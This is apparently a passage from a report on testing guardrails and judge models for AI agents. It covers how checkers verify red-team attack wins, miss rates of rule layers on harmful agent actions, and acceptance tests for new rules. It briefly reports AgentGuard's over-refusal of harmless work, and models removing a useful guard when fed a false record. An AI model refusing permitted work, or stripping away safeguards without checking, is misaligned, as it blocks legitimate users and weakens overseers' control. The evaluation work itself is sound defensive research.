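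The first check tests whether the prescribed value can still be recovered from the attack, even if it is written in unusual characters. The best checker was Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on attacks with the value and on attacks without it, was 97.3% on 800 of the attacker's own examples and 98.3% on 1,200 from a public set. It wrongly accepted 2.5% and 1.5%, respectively, of the attacks that lacked the value. Claude Opus 4.8 was almost as accurate but took 3.6 seconds per check, against Jev's 0.18. The bank's system already withheld the reward when it found no exact match, so the main benefit of adding a checker would probably be recognising disguised values that exact matching misses.

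For the second check, Jev received the text of the intended policy along with the attack and the response. The researchers tested it on 274 wins that Opus had credited to the wrong policy, each reviewed by one of the authors. Jev rejected 223 of them (81.4%). In the wider records, it rejected about a third of the violations that Opus had credited. Some of those may also have been Opus's mistakes, but nobody reviewed them. So Jev seems to reject known false wins much more often than wins in general.

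The researchers also trained a small model on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%. This is weak evidence that the model would reject false wins, because it may have learned Opus's mistakes too, and the researchers did not test it on the 274 cases.

Liu and colleagues tested both checks only on recorded attacks. They did not measure whether either check would help the attacker find more real weaknesses or lead to better guardrails. They also selected the 274 cases because Opus's explanations looked doubtful, so we can't use that number to estimate how common false wins are.

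### Testing on the cases that shaped the rules

Even a genuine failure can give misleading results if the company uses it both to write a rule and to test it. To test AgentTrust's rule layer, Yang froze a version of the rules and then wrote 630 test actions. When an action exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the action in the test. On this set, the updated rules missed 6.1% of the harmful actions and had a false alarm rate of 2.1%. On a separate external set, they missed 52.9% of the harmful actions (46 of 87) and had a false alarm rate of 22.4%.

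Adapting the rules to the test explains little of the first result. Yang later ran the frozen rules on the same actions and found that the additions had changed the verdict on only one of the 344 harmful ones, which accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of a 47-point gap.

This comparison doesn't rule out every effect of reuse. The updated rules gave the right verdict on all 130 actions in the first two batches, but on only about 96% of the 500 in the later ones. If the true error rate had been 4% throughout, the chance of no errors in the first 130 would have been about 0.5%. Either those actions were easier, or the rules fitted them unusually well. The same project wrote the rules and the actions, so even the frozen rules may do worse on actions written by others.

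Most of the gap seems to come from the change of domain. The external set concentrates on cloud permissions, databases, software supply chains and similar subjects, and pairs many harmful actions with harmless ones that look almost the same. But in Yang's tests, all five judges missed a smaller share of the harmful actions in the external set than in the set of 630.

A pack of additional cloud rules gives a rough idea of how much better coverage could reduce the miss rate. Yang wrote the pack using separate development cases, then tested it on the external set. It caught 17 of the 46 actions previously missed, lowering the miss rate from 52.9% to 33.3% with no change in the false alarm rate. Some of the remaining 29 missed actions may be impossible to catch from the text alone.

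Reusing a test set can still mislead a company, even if nobody writes a rule for a particular test case. Suppose the company tries 20 versions of a judge, each with a true miss rate of 10%, on the same 100 forged invoices. If their errors are independent, the best version will miss only about 5 on average. The company would seem to have halved its miss rate, but it would only have chosen the luckiest version. In a test on 100 new forgeries, that version would miss 10 on average.

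### Acceptance tests for a new guardrail

These cases suggest that a new guardrail should meet five requirements before it can block anything. It should address a confirmed failure, improve results on held-out cases, improve the stack as a whole, cause no loss on harmless work, and come with a way to remove it. Researchers have tried each of these, but apparently never all five on the same guardrail.

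For the duplicate-payment rule, the ledger can confirm the failure by showing that the company owed £2,000 and paid £4,000. The same test kept the needless guard out of the board game. Where no such record exists, two judges could review the case. Yang tried this with a judge that consults a memory of past verdicts, storing a verdict only if a second judge agreed with it. This discarded 38% of the verdicts but raised the share of correct ones in the memory from 70% to 97%. The judge was then right on 84% of 98 difficult actions, compared with 72% when the memory stored every verdict.

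Part of that gain may be luck, since a memory built from the true labels reached only 79%. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a ledger. The test is for rules that someone proposes to fix a particular failure, so the company should not demand a past failure for every rule. For example, it can justify a daily spending cap before anyone has overspent.

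Dai and Wang ran the second test, which uses held-out cases, on AgentGuard, and Yang ran it on the cloud rules. A company with only three known double payments cannot learn much by splitting them between writing a rule and testing it. It could write the rule from one and test it on the other two, then ask someone who has not seen the rule to construct more test cases. If the company changes the rule after seeing the results, it needs new cases for the next test.

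Yang's cloud rules passed that test but caught nothing that the judges had missed, so the company should also test the whole stack. It should run every layer on the held-out cases with and without the new rule, and count the frauds and errors that still get through. If someone proposes several rules together, the company should also remove them one at a time, so that it doesn't accept a useless rule because the others work.

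Tests on harmful cases will not reveal a problem like AgentGuard's over-refusal, so the rule must also be tested on harmless payments. This is the easiest test to do well, because harmless payments are usually plentiful. If the rule stops none of 300 randomly chosen legitimate payments, the company can be 95% confident that the rule's false alarm rate is below about 1%. The sample should include unusual cases such as refunds and payments by instalment.

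The payments must also differ from one another. Yang reports that AgentTrust blocked no harmless action in a simulation of 45,000 actions, but the simulation repeatedly replayed recorded verdicts. These apparently came from the external set, which contains only 58 harmless actions. Even if AgentTrust blocked none of 58 distinct harmless actions, its true rate of blocking such actions could still be about 5%. The count of blocked actions also excludes harmless actions that AgentTrust sent to a human or flagged with a warning, which can also delay work.

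A way to remove the rule matters because a useless rule may never cause a visible problem. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues asked models to review a set of guards that included useless ones. The models removed the useless guards 88% of the time when asked only to look again, and 94% of the time when they had an accurate record of what each guard had achieved. But when the record wrongly described a useful guard as worthless, the models followed it without checking and removed that guard 96% of the time.

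Replaying old failures with the rule switched off is therefore a safer way to decide whether to keep it, and the company could schedule the replay when it adds the rule. A rule against a rare but serious loss may be worth keeping even if it has blocked nothing for a year, as long as the replay still includes the failure that justified it.
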